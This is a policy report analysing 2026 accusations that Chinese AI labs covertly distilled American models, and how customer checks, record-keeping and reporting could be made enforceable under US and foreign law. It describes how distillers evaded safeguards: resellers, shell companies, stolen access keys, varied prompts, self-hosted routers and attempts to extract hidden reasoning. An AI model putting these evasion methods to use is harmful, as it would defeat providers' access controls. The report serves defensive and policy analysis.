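Anthropic's definition of illicit distillation covers covert, industrial-scale campaigns, but not every exchange in such a campaign produces a new training example. Anthropic says Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If Moonshot discarded the rest, those exchanges replaced answers from its own model, Kimi, without helping to train it. During one ten-day period, Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up material it had already collected.

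Other cases involved little or no direct copying of answers to new questions. Xiaomi replayed its own customers' conversations through Claude and had Claude improve or grade them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. Because the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had created it to collect conversations. That is possible, but a reseller in China might sell only American models because its customers cannot buy them directly.

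Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude. Outsiders could have tested this claim and the similar one about Moonshot. A researcher could send prompts, each containing a random string, to DeepSeek or Moonshot's Kimi, then ask Anthropic which strings had reached Claude. Anthropic could not guess the strings, so a correct answer would prove that the requests had been forwarded. The test works only while a company is still forwarding requests.

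### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI made its accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to the House committee on China, eleven days before Anthropic's first post. The News quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used "obfuscated third-party routers" to hide where requests came from. OpenAI also said the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. The quoted passages don't give the number of accounts or requests. According to Taipei Times (2026), distillation seems to have continued despite OpenAI's efforts to block it.

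On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July that tried to extract hidden reasoning. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users but attributed only a core cluster to people linked to Moonshot. Those people may not have been acting for the company.

Google was more cautious about who was responsible. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently intended to reproduce the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the full reasoning. The report names no company behind the campaign and attributes such attempts in general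 to researchers and private companies around the world.

These figures are not directly comparable because Google counted prompts in one campaign, OpenAI counted users, and Anthropic counted exchanges by several companies. An exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming task. Anthropic's higher numbers may mean that Chinese developers preferred Claude, but they may also mean that Anthropic searched harder or published more of what it found.

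### How reliable the evidence is

OpenAI and Google share Anthropic's commercial interest and also chose which cases to publish. IBTimes UK points out that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would establish that the alleged campaigns against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took place.

Just Security regards OpenAI's memo as corroboration of Anthropic's findings. The memo makes it less likely that the findings were invented, since two rival companies described DeepSeek as using similar methods. But the companies share information about suspected distillers, so their attributions may not be fully independent. If one company wrongly linked a reseller to DeepSeek and passed that on, the other could repeat the mistake.

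Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how often it mistakes other customers for distillers. A company testing Claude before buying it, or an evaluator such as CAISI, might send thousands of similar questions, as distillers do. Programmers in China who only want help with their code may use the same resellers as the laboratories. Complaints would not reveal how often Anthropic makes this mistake, because a programmer who broke its rules by using a reseller has little reason to appeal.

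Undetected distillation is just as hard to estimate. A developer could measure how much it misses by having its own staff run disguised campaigns and counting how many its investigators find. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a related test, in which OpenAI used automated attacks to see whether outsiders could recover hidden reasoning. The average success rate fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how often an attack works, so they don't show how often OpenAI notices one.

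Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. In July talks with American officials, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the accusations as preparation for further sanctions and export controls. The center may be right about American motives, but the accusations could still be true.

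The NSA, CISA and FBI supported the developers' main claim in their joint warning in September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from American models. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but their descriptions of the individual campaigns do not distinguish it from what the developers told them.

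Some details in the warning are also doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models on GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in early 2025, and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. The agencies may have meant a later version of V3, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. They also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report describes an attempt by Z.ai to distill Fable but mentions none by Moonshot.

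The best check independent of the developers' logs is Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for its article in The Straits Times. Chinese researchers describe using American models to answer questions, write code and solve difficult problems, and companies describe software that automates the process. They had no obvious reason to invent this. The documents confirm that Chinese researchers and companies commonly train on American models' answers, but not that a particular laboratory controlled particular accounts or sent 151 million requests.

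Several leading Chinese developers very likely collected American models' answers on a large scale in 2026. The attributions to DeepSeek and Moonshot are the most credible because both Anthropic and OpenAI made them. The exact counts are much less certain.

### How new defenses change what developers can see

Claude now summarizes its reasoning before it responds, so newly collected conversations are less useful to laboratories that buy them from resellers. To get the full reasoning, a laboratory has to try to extract it from the model, which leaves a record that Anthropic can search.

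Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it suspects that they are reselling access or are in a country it does not serve. This gives it better information about suspicious accounts, but not about those that never attract attention. It also does not stop resellers from using a legitimate company's stolen access key, because the account belongs to a real customer with valid identity documents.

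A developer that bans accounts faster limits the damage but may learn less about the campaign. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. Anthropic might not have seen MiniMax switch to a new model if it had ended that campaign as quickly. Anthropic says it now tries to identify the organization behind a whole network of accounts before acting, rather than banning the accounts one by one.

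Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. This is hard to verify, because any campaign Anthropic fails to detect is missing from its figures. According to sources cited by The Information, a technology news site, the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories toward OpenAI, and DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. If the sources are right, Anthropic's records would show a steep fall in Chinese use of Claude even though Chinese use of all American models had fallen much less.

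## Making API customer checks enforceable

American developers decide for themselves whom they serve and how closely they check customers. A strict developer can stop a laboratory from using its own model but not other American developers' models, and it has no duty to tell the government what it finds.

### What developers do voluntarily

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not offer their APIs in mainland China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled companies abroad, including any that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China.

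Anthropic and OpenAI also place restrictions on using their models' output to train competing models, according to The Straits Times, and Google's terms for its Gemini API have contained a similar rule. A customer who breaks these terms risks losing their account.

OpenAI introduced a stronger check in April 2025. To use some of its advanced models, organizations must submit a government ID from a supported country, and each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. This makes it harder to open thousands of accounts. But an ID identifies a person and does not show who owns the organization or who will use the model's answers. Anthropic asks for identification mainly when it already suspects something.

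Developers exchange some information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that this exchange remained limited because companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed. xAI did not belong to the forum in June, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The forum avoids lobbying for particular policies, partly to protect its role as a channel for these exchanges.

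CNAS argues that developers have good reason to stop distillation, because they lose more by helping a competitor than they earn from its queries. Cloud companies have less reason, since they also sell access to models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. They also promise confidentiality; Amazon, for example, guarantees that users' inputs and model outputs "are not shared with any model ...". Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give customers a single interface to many companies' models, earn more as usage grows. Legal duties would therefore change the behavior of cloud companies and intermediaries most. Developers need them too, if only to make their records comparable.

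### What the government has asked for

| Measure | Date | What it asks of American model companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | 23 April 2026 | To work with the government on best practices |
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | June 2026 | To help protect models, if they are willing |
| Treasury's threat of sanctions | 23 July 2026 | Nothing; it is aimed at Chinese companies |
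| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory AA26-251A | 8 September 2026 | To watch for signs of distillation |
| H.R. 8283, a House bill | Introduced 15 April 2026 | To share information voluntarily |

None of these measures requires developers to identify customers or disclose records. NSTM-4 went to the heads of federal agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The passages Just Security quotes commit the government to telling companies about the actors and their tactics, helping companies coordinate, and developing best practices. The government also promised to "explore a range of measures" against the distillers.

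NSPM-11 directs the defense secretary and the head of the NSA to develop protocols against the theft and copying of models (Government Executive, 2026). They are to work with "willing private-sector companies" (quoted in The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*). The memorandum's classified annex may go further, but instructions to officials do not by themselves bind private companies.

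The September advisory was meant to raise awareness, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. In it, the three agencies claim that distillation campaigns are "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. No American developer had to hand over the records that could test this strong claim about dependence.

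Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. OpenAI might still be allowed to answer requests from a company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, because CNAS explains that the department has not treated a model's answers as items under its export rules. Blocking sanctions would forbid OpenAI from serving the company. They would also give every American developer and cloud company a reason to investigate its customers, because US sanctions law can penalize even a company that did not know its customer was blocked.

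### The bill on model extraction

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would give the government a formal role. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. In June he offered its text as an amendment to a larger bill. Like the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8283 will lapse in January 2027 if it has not become law.

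The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The queries used for extraction must also evade access controls, rely on false credentials or break terms that forbid such training. The government could infer a customer's purpose from the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, a focus on particular capabilities, or timing that matches another model's development.

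A developer's own terms would thus help determine what counts as an attack and who counts as a "fraudulent account network provider", which the bill defines as a foreign company that knowingly sells access forbidden by a developer's location restrictions. If one developer opened its API to China and another did not, only selling access to the second developer's model could lead to sanctions.

The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the attackers and their account suppliers. The department would also have to estimate how many attacks were attempted over the previous two calendar years and assess the consequences of the successful ones. It would publish a list of attackers and update its report to Congress annually for three years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283,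 Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

Such an assessment could be the best public source on distillation so far, but developers would take part voluntarily. Commerce would have to set up a confidential channel for their information, but the bill's provisions on this assessment do not require developers to keep two years of records for Commerce to examine.

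The bill would also require a vote on adding companies to the Entity List, but only for attacks that happen after Commerce finishes its assessment. The deadlines for the assessment and the vote are 30 days apart. A company that stopped its attacks before the assessment was finished would not face the vote, no matter how much it had collected in 2026. BIS could still list the company under its existing powers, and the bill would let the president block its property.

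### What outside groups propose

Outside proposals mostly aim to punish Chinese laboratories and help American companies cooperate. In March, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) recommended considering the laboratories for the Entity List. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also suggested minimum defensive standards for access controls and detection, to be developed under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These would mainly help smaller model providers, cloud platforms and routing services. IAPS did not say that companies would have to follow the standards, or what companies would have to verify about a customer.

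IAPS also wants the government to consider using a 2022 law that requires sanctions for significant trade secret theft. Just Security thinks this law is a weaker basis than the president's emergency economic powers, because it is unclear whether a model's answers are trade secrets. In a second memo, whose main title is also *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS asks Congress to resolve this by declaring that extraction attacks count as significant trade secret theft. Just Security's caution seems justified for ordinary answers, which a developer sells to anyone who meets its terms. Hidden reasoning traces are more plausibly secret, since the developer tries to keep them from customers.

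Just Security proposes first putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then prohibiting particular services to them, and imposing full blocking sanctions only if they continue. It expects this gradual approach to leave room for negotiation, but warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

CNAS comes closest to proposing a requirement to check customers. It would blacklist foreign routing services that have carried distillation traffic and lack adequate know-your-customer controls. A service that wanted to stay off the blacklist would have to identify its users. For American companies, however, CNAS recommends a voluntary forum for comparing suspicious activity.

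Forum members would exchange hashes, short codes computed from a text, so they could recognize the same prompt without showing each other its contents. Distillers vary their prompts, and changing a single word completely changes an ordinary hash. The forum would therefore need a method that gives similar prompts similar codes, but those codes would reveal more about what customers wrote.

These proposals could make distillation riskier and easier to detect, but they would not produce a regular count of it. To get one, the government would need to require the same checks and reports from every company that sells access to a frontier model. Congress could require this by law, or the president could try to use the emergency powers behind the 2024 draft rule for cloud providers.

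### Why a token threshold is hard to set

The November 2026 rule on chips sets a threshold of 12 million TPP per data center. A similar threshold for API customers might count tokens, but this wouldn't work because the token counts of campaigns and ordinary customers overlap too much.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. If a programmer with an automated coding tool sends 850 requests of that length a day, the comparison looks like this:

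| Use | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Average account in the February campaigns, in total | 6–17 million |
| One heavy programmer, per month | 240–640 million |
| Examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 (Epoch AI estimate) | 6.4 billion |
| All three February campaigns | 150–400 billion |

If the government set the threshold at 6.4 billion tokens a month, the size of R1's set of examples, a software company with 10 to 27 heavy programmers would exceed it. The average account in the campaigns would have used at most 0.3 percent of that amount over its entire life. The government could add up usage across accounts that belong to the same customer, but it would first have to identify those accounts, which is the purpose of the check.

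Spending has the same problem. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the average campaign account would have cost between $60 and $170 in total, while renting enough chips to train Kimi K2.5 would cost about $20 million. Flat-rate subscriptions further weaken the link between spending and usage, because heavy and light users pay the same.

A threshold works better for chips than for tokens because a large training run needs many chips on a fast network, usually in one place, while a distiller can collect answers through thousands of accounts over several months and combine them in one file. The value of a token also varies far more than the speed of a chip. When Chinese developers use an American model to grade their own model's attempts, each answer may be only a few tokens long. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build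 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, according to The Straits Times. Even at 25,000 tokens per answer, the total would be 125 million tokens, which a programmer who uses AI heavily could use in less than a week.

### Which customers to check

A model's capability is a better basis for deciding who the scheme should cover. If an open-weight model is as good as a closed one, a laboratory can use the open-weight model as the teacher, and checking the closed model's customers achieves little. The scheme could therefore cover only closed models that perform clearly better than the best open-weight ones on CAISI's private tests. If open-weight models continued to lag by four to eight months, most models would leave the scheme within a year of release.

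For covered models, developers would verify the identity of every API customer, because exempting small accounts would exclude most of a campaign from the checks. They would trace ownership to the ultimate parent only for high-volume customers, groups of accounts that appear connected, and all resellers. OpenAI's existing ID check suggests that the identity requirement is practical, though people without an accepted ID would lose access.

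Ownership checks would cost small companies more than large companies, which already have compliance departments. The volume limit would exempt most small companies that build applications on a covered model. Most small model developers would also be exempt, because their models are rarely ahead of the best open-weight ones. CNAS mentions specialized developers, such as World Labs and Chai Discovery, that lack adequate defenses against distillers who might target them. Voluntary guidance makes more sense for these developers than mandatory checks.

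Foreign customers might still object. A manufacturer in India may not want to give ownership records to an American company that reports to the US government, and could download a Chinese open-weight model instead. American developers would lose some revenue, but the loss should be limited if the checks cover only models with no equally capable open-weight alternative. Losing these customers would also matter little for measuring Chinese dependence, because a laboratory that wants the best available teacher model would have no equivalent open model to switch to.

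### Clouds, routers and resellers

The company that receives the customer's request should carry out the check. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon could verify the customer and report directly to the government without giving Anthropic any prompts or answers. Just Security considers cloud companies' concerns about compliance costs legitimate. Amazon could reduce those costs by verifying each customer once for all the covered models it sells.

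Routing companies can link each request to its sender, but nothing requires them to share that information. A rule could require developers to serve a router only if it identifies its own customers and accepts audits. American routers depend on access to American models, so they would have a strong incentive to comply. A distiller can avoid these companies by running free routing software such as LiteLLM on its own machines. In that case, no other company can tell the developer who sent the requests, and the developer has to rely on checking the accounts.

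Unauthorized resellers, which CNAS calls "transfer stations", are the hardest part of the chain to regulate. One seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has made more than 50,000 transactions. The reseller CloseAI lists banned accounts among its normal operating costs. Identity checks would raise that cost because each replacement account would need another usable identity, but they would not raise it for resellers who use stolen access keys.

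Lawsuits can reach some of these businesses. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which illustrates how hard it would be for an American regulator acting alone to enforce a ban on resale.

### Records and reports

Developers and clouds would have to keep records for longer than a typical investigation takes. Three years would cover the two calendar years that Commerce would examine under H.R. 8283. The records should include the customer's verified identity, payment details, IP addresses, the model used, the number of tokens and the times of requests. Developers and clouds could still delete the prompts of customers with no-retention contracts.

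Many customers would worry about trade secrets. A drug company's prompts may reveal which molecules it is testing, and even the timing of its requests could suggest when a project is nearly finished. H.R. 8283 would bar Commerce from publishing confidential information from a model's owner without the owner's permission, but it does not give the owner's customers the same right. A mandatory scheme should give customers that right and keep prompts out of routine reports. Investigators would then sometimes lack the evidence to tell distillation from ordinary use, but that is acceptable for customers who have passed an ownership check.

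Commerce is the natural agency to receive the reports, since BIS already administers the chip rules and could compare a laboratory's use of rented chips with its use of American models. Companies would report suspected campaigns as they found them. Every quarter, they would also report total tokens by the country of the customer's ultimate parent, including how many went to customers whose end users they could not identify. The number for unidentified end users matters because a fall in identified Chinese use could mean that more of it had moved to resellers. A company that found no campaigns would have to report that too, and describe how it had looked for them.

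### Audits and penalties

The government should penalize companies for skipping checks, destroying records or filing false reports, but not for being deceived by a convincing forgery. If developers were fined for every distiller they missed, they would have reason to ban customers on weak evidence, which would most hurt people who legitimately send many similar requests. The fine for skipping checks would have to exceed what a company saves by skipping them.

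Besides inspecting paperwork, auditors could run disguised distillation campaigns through a reseller on a Chinese shopping platform, marking each prompt with a random string, and check whether the developer had flagged the accounts that sent them. Repeating this every quarter with different resellers would give Commerce an estimate of how much distillation each developer misses. The estimate would be less reliable for distillation by the most careful laboratories, because auditors could copy only the methods they knew about.

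## Legal and privacy limits on monitoring

Companies that sell compute or model access can collect almost any information a business customer agrees to provide. US law sets stricter limits on what they may share with the government, and the strictest limits apply to the contents of messages. The main statute is the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986. Congress designed its rules on government access for investigations, so they suit an agency that suspects a particular customer better than one that wants to measure total use by Chinese customers.

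| Data | How the US government can get it from an American provider | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership | Subpoena for name, address and payment details; probably a court order for ownership | Clear for the listed details, untested for ownership |
| Usage totals for one customer | Subpoena for session times; court order for most other usage records | Mostly clear |
| Technical telemetry | Probably a court order | Untested |
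| Prompts, answers and code | Warrant | Normal practice, but few rulings on AI |

### Records and contents

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) distinguishes between contents, meaning the substance of a message, and records, meaning other information about a customer. 18 U.S.C. § 2702 forbids providers to disclose contents to "any person or entity" and separately forbids them to give records to the government. It makes exceptions when customers consent and when providers are protecting their own rights or property. The second exception probably covers Anthropic when it reports accounts it believes are distilling Claude, but a quarterly report on every customer would be hard to justify that way.

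The government can also compel disclosure. With a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, a federal agency can get a customer's name, address, network address, session times, type of service and means of payment. That list doesn't include who owns the customer, so if Amazon had traced a customer to Alibaba, it could argue that BIS needed a court order to see that finding. It could make the same argument about chip-hours or token counts, unless they qualify as session records.

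To get such an order, the government must show specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. An agency that only wants to measure how much compute Chinese companies rent has no such investigation, so it would need either a new law or customers' consent, which providers could write into their contracts. The November 2026 rule on remote access largely avoids this problem because it puts the duty on chip suppliers, and selling a server is not a communications or computing service.

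Power, temperature and traffic readings do not reveal the contents of messages, so courts would probably treat them as records. A live feed of the internet addresses a customer communicates with would require a different court order, under the Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices statute. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* explains that this statute and the SCA are both parts of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Providers would also have to change their practices. Tan notes that they generally say they do not monitor workloads, although they could.

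Very detailed readings from a rented cluster might also raise a constitutional question. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city had searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable. A cluster is not a home, but courts have not settled how to treat second-by-second readings from one.

### Whether the act covers a model API

The SCA applies to services that let users send or receive messages and to those that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", as quoted in Mondaq's *Stored Communications Act Practical Considerations*. Renting out chips over the internet fits the second description almost literally. An operator that builds a cluster for one customer might still argue that it does not serve the public.

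Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the act covers AI companies and that both prompts and answers are contents. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, although no person is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as contents. Surveillance law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell reach the same conclusion from the act's history. They have proposed that Congress define "processing services" to reflect modern systems.

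The government appears to agree. A Homeland Security agent cited the SCA in an application for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have reused a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok. OpenAI's policy is to disclose users' content to law enforcement only under a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas.

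The act protects contents held by a computing service only if the provider is not allowed to access them for purposes other than storage and processing. A compute provider that cannot read its customers' data clearly meets this condition, but a model developer that is allowed to search prompts for abuse or train on them might not. Under this condition, a Chinese company's code on a rented American chip therefore has firmer protection than its prompts to Claude. In 2024, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to rule that the act did not let Snap and Meta withhold users' messages, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the case. Even if a model developer fails this condition, the act could still cover it as a messaging service.

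### What the Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose its protection for information they give to a company. The doctrine comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), on a bank customer's checks and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), on dialed phone numbers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone location records, because they reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them.

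In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court went further and protected even two hours of location data stored by Google. The Court compared these data to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. It did not decide whether the warrant in the case was valid.

A company's bill for rented chips looks much more like the bank records in *Miller* than the personal location history in *Carpenter*. The *Carpenter* ruling also expressly did not address collection for foreign affairs or national security. The Fourth Amendment therefore probably allows Congress to require reports of business customers' names, ownership and total usage, even if some of the customers are American.

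Best Lawyers argues that *Chatrie* alone does not protect prompts, because a chat log is not location data, and relies instead on *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 case in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for emails held by a provider. But Pennsylvania's highest court has held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon. A prompt can resemble either an email or a search, so whether the Constitution protects prompts remains an open question. Even so, the SCA and current government practice suggest that the government would need a warrant to obtain prompts from a covered provider.

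Investigators looking into distillation might have a suspicious prompt but not know who sent it. They could seek a warrant for every account that had used the prompt, which Pfefferkorn calls a reverse prompt warrant. Such a warrant would expose innocent customers who had sent the same text. OpenAI would probably resist, because its policy requires demands to identify specific accounts. Google received similar warrants for data on everyone near a crime scene, and at one point these made up more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. It eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

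The best precedent for mandatory customer records is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep customer records and report large cash transactions. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that significantly expanding the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions. Congress could rely on this case to require compute providers to identify their customers, but the case gives less support for requiring routine reports on what customers compute.

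Providers have rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. The city could still require hotels to keep registers, but it had to let a hotel challenge an inspection before punishing the hotel for refusing. BIS could meet this requirement by issuing a subpoena that the provider can contest.

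Regular bulk reports are harder to defend. In 2019, a federal judge blocked a New York City law that required Airbnb and similar companies to hand over data on their hosts every month. The judge found that the companies were likely to win their Fourth Amendment claim. Compute providers could cite this decision against monthly lists of named customers. The government could answer that its interest in export controls is stronger than a city's interest in policing short-term rentals.

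### Customers outside the United States

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that foreign companies operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. They may still have rights under American statutes. In 2011, a federal appeals court held that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 protected a foreign citizen's emails on Microsoft's American servers. Alibaba, operating from Hangzhou, therefore could not invoke the Fourth Amendment, but the government could still need legal process to get Alibaba's records from an American cloud company.

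Intelligence agencies can also use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which, according to Tan, lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. Section 702 of the act does not require a judge to approve each target. Pervaiz (2026) explains that the SCA's definitions of covered services also shape Section 702. A model developer that must protect its customers' prompts under the SCA may therefore also have to help with surveillance if the government orders it to.

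Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer data centers in other countries to those in the United States, partly because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. If so, the records easiest for the government to obtain would understate Chinese use of American chips. Intelligence findings are also usually secret, so outside researchers could not check an estimate that relied on them.

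### Sharing information with competitors

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information is not automatically illegal, and courts look at the purpose and likely effects of the exchange. Anthropic would reveal little about prices or strategy by telling OpenAI which payment card was used for hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Exchanging lists of their biggest customers would carry more legal risk. Agreeing to refuse a particular company would be riskier still, because a court might treat the agreement as a group boycott. It is safer for each developer to decide separately whom to ban.

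Heim and Egan suggested that compute providers could reduce antitrust concerns by sending information only to the government. A government analyst could then combine the reports without revealing one provider's customers to another. This would work for measuring use, but developers trying to stop a campaign would learn less from each other.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies more legal certainty when they share some kinds of information. It covers sharing among private companies as well as with the government, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. It exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes, and protects them from certain lawsuits.

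Whether this includes distillation is debatable. A stolen access key is clearly a cybersecurity matter, but the act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and a laboratory that pays for ordinary answers may not threaten any computer system's security. A developer could argue that its business terms are not consumer terms and that extracting a model's hidden reasoning breaches confidentiality. Even if the developer were right, the government could use the information mainly for cybersecurity and for addressing certain crimes, and the act does not permit using it to measure China's dependence.

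The act may also lapse. Congress has extended it to 11 December 2026, and a House defense bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. On 3 December, the Senate began work on a funding bill that might also carry the defense bill, but its text was not yet available, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). If the act expires, companies may still exchange information, but without its special protections.

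### What BIS may publish

The Export Control Reform Act bars BIS from publicly releasing license applications and other information it collects under the act, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorization. Congressional committees can still ask for export control information.

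These rules make it easier for operators to answer honestly, because their competitors will not see the answers. They also probably prevent outside researchers from obtaining the license applications, due by February 2027, for existing Chinese rentals. BIS could publish totals that do not reveal individual companies. CAISI, which is in the same department as BIS, might be able to use the detailed records internally.

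### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, not companies. A Beijing company's ownership of a customer in Amsterdam is therefore not personal data, but the names of the customer's directors and individual owners are, and so are many records of what its employees typed.

Anyone who handles personal data in the EU needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. One ground is complying with a legal obligation, but the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a US export rule does not qualify. A data center operator could instead rely on its legitimate interest in buying chips, but it would have to show that it needed the data for this purpose and that the interests of the people concerned did not outweigh its own. Sending the data to the United States also requires a valid basis for the transfer, such as contract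 clauses approved by the European Commission.

Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU countries may recognize or enforce a foreign court or agency's order to hand over personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company therefore cannot rely on a US order alone to justify disclosure, though it may have another legal basis for the transfer.

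The EU's Data Act adds a similar safeguard for non-personal data. It requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from getting this data when access would conflict with EU or member-state law. The requirement plainly covers files that customers store in the cloud, but it is less clear whether it covers a provider's own customer list.

American companies with data centers in Europe face the conflict between US and foreign law most directly. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it abroad. Congress acknowledged in findings in the U.S. Code (2018) that foreign law may prohibit disclosures that US law requires. Allison and Triolo describe a political and popular backlash against the act in France. They also report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron that a US proposal to make cloud companies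 check their customers threatened privacy and trade secrets.

### Chinese law and the host countries

China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Its Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar rule. Neither clearly applies to a customer list that Datasection keeps in Japan. But if an American agency asked Tencent to prove what it had trained in Japan, Tencent could say it needed Beijing's permission to release records kept in Shenzhen.

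The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law creates a different risk. It forbids organizations from carrying out or assisting with discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and it lets those companies sue for damages in Chinese courts. In May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who enforced American restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking this law. Beijing could make the same argument against an operator that names Alibaba to its chip supplier or cancels Alibaba's contract.

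It is not settled whether answering a supplier's question counts as helping to enforce a foreign measure. The threat matters most to operators with staff, property or important customers in China. Operators without such ties have more to fear from losing access to Nvidia chips.

Under international law, one state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without consent, so BIS needs Malaysia's permission to inspect a data center there. It can, however, make future chip supplies depend on cooperation. Host countries have their own objections to customer checks. Tan expects the checks to reduce host countries' revenue, lose them business relationships, and increase American authority over infrastructure on their soil. Malaysia may therefore prefer to collect the information itself, even if it does not object to the checks themselves.

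### A European data center's answer to its supplier

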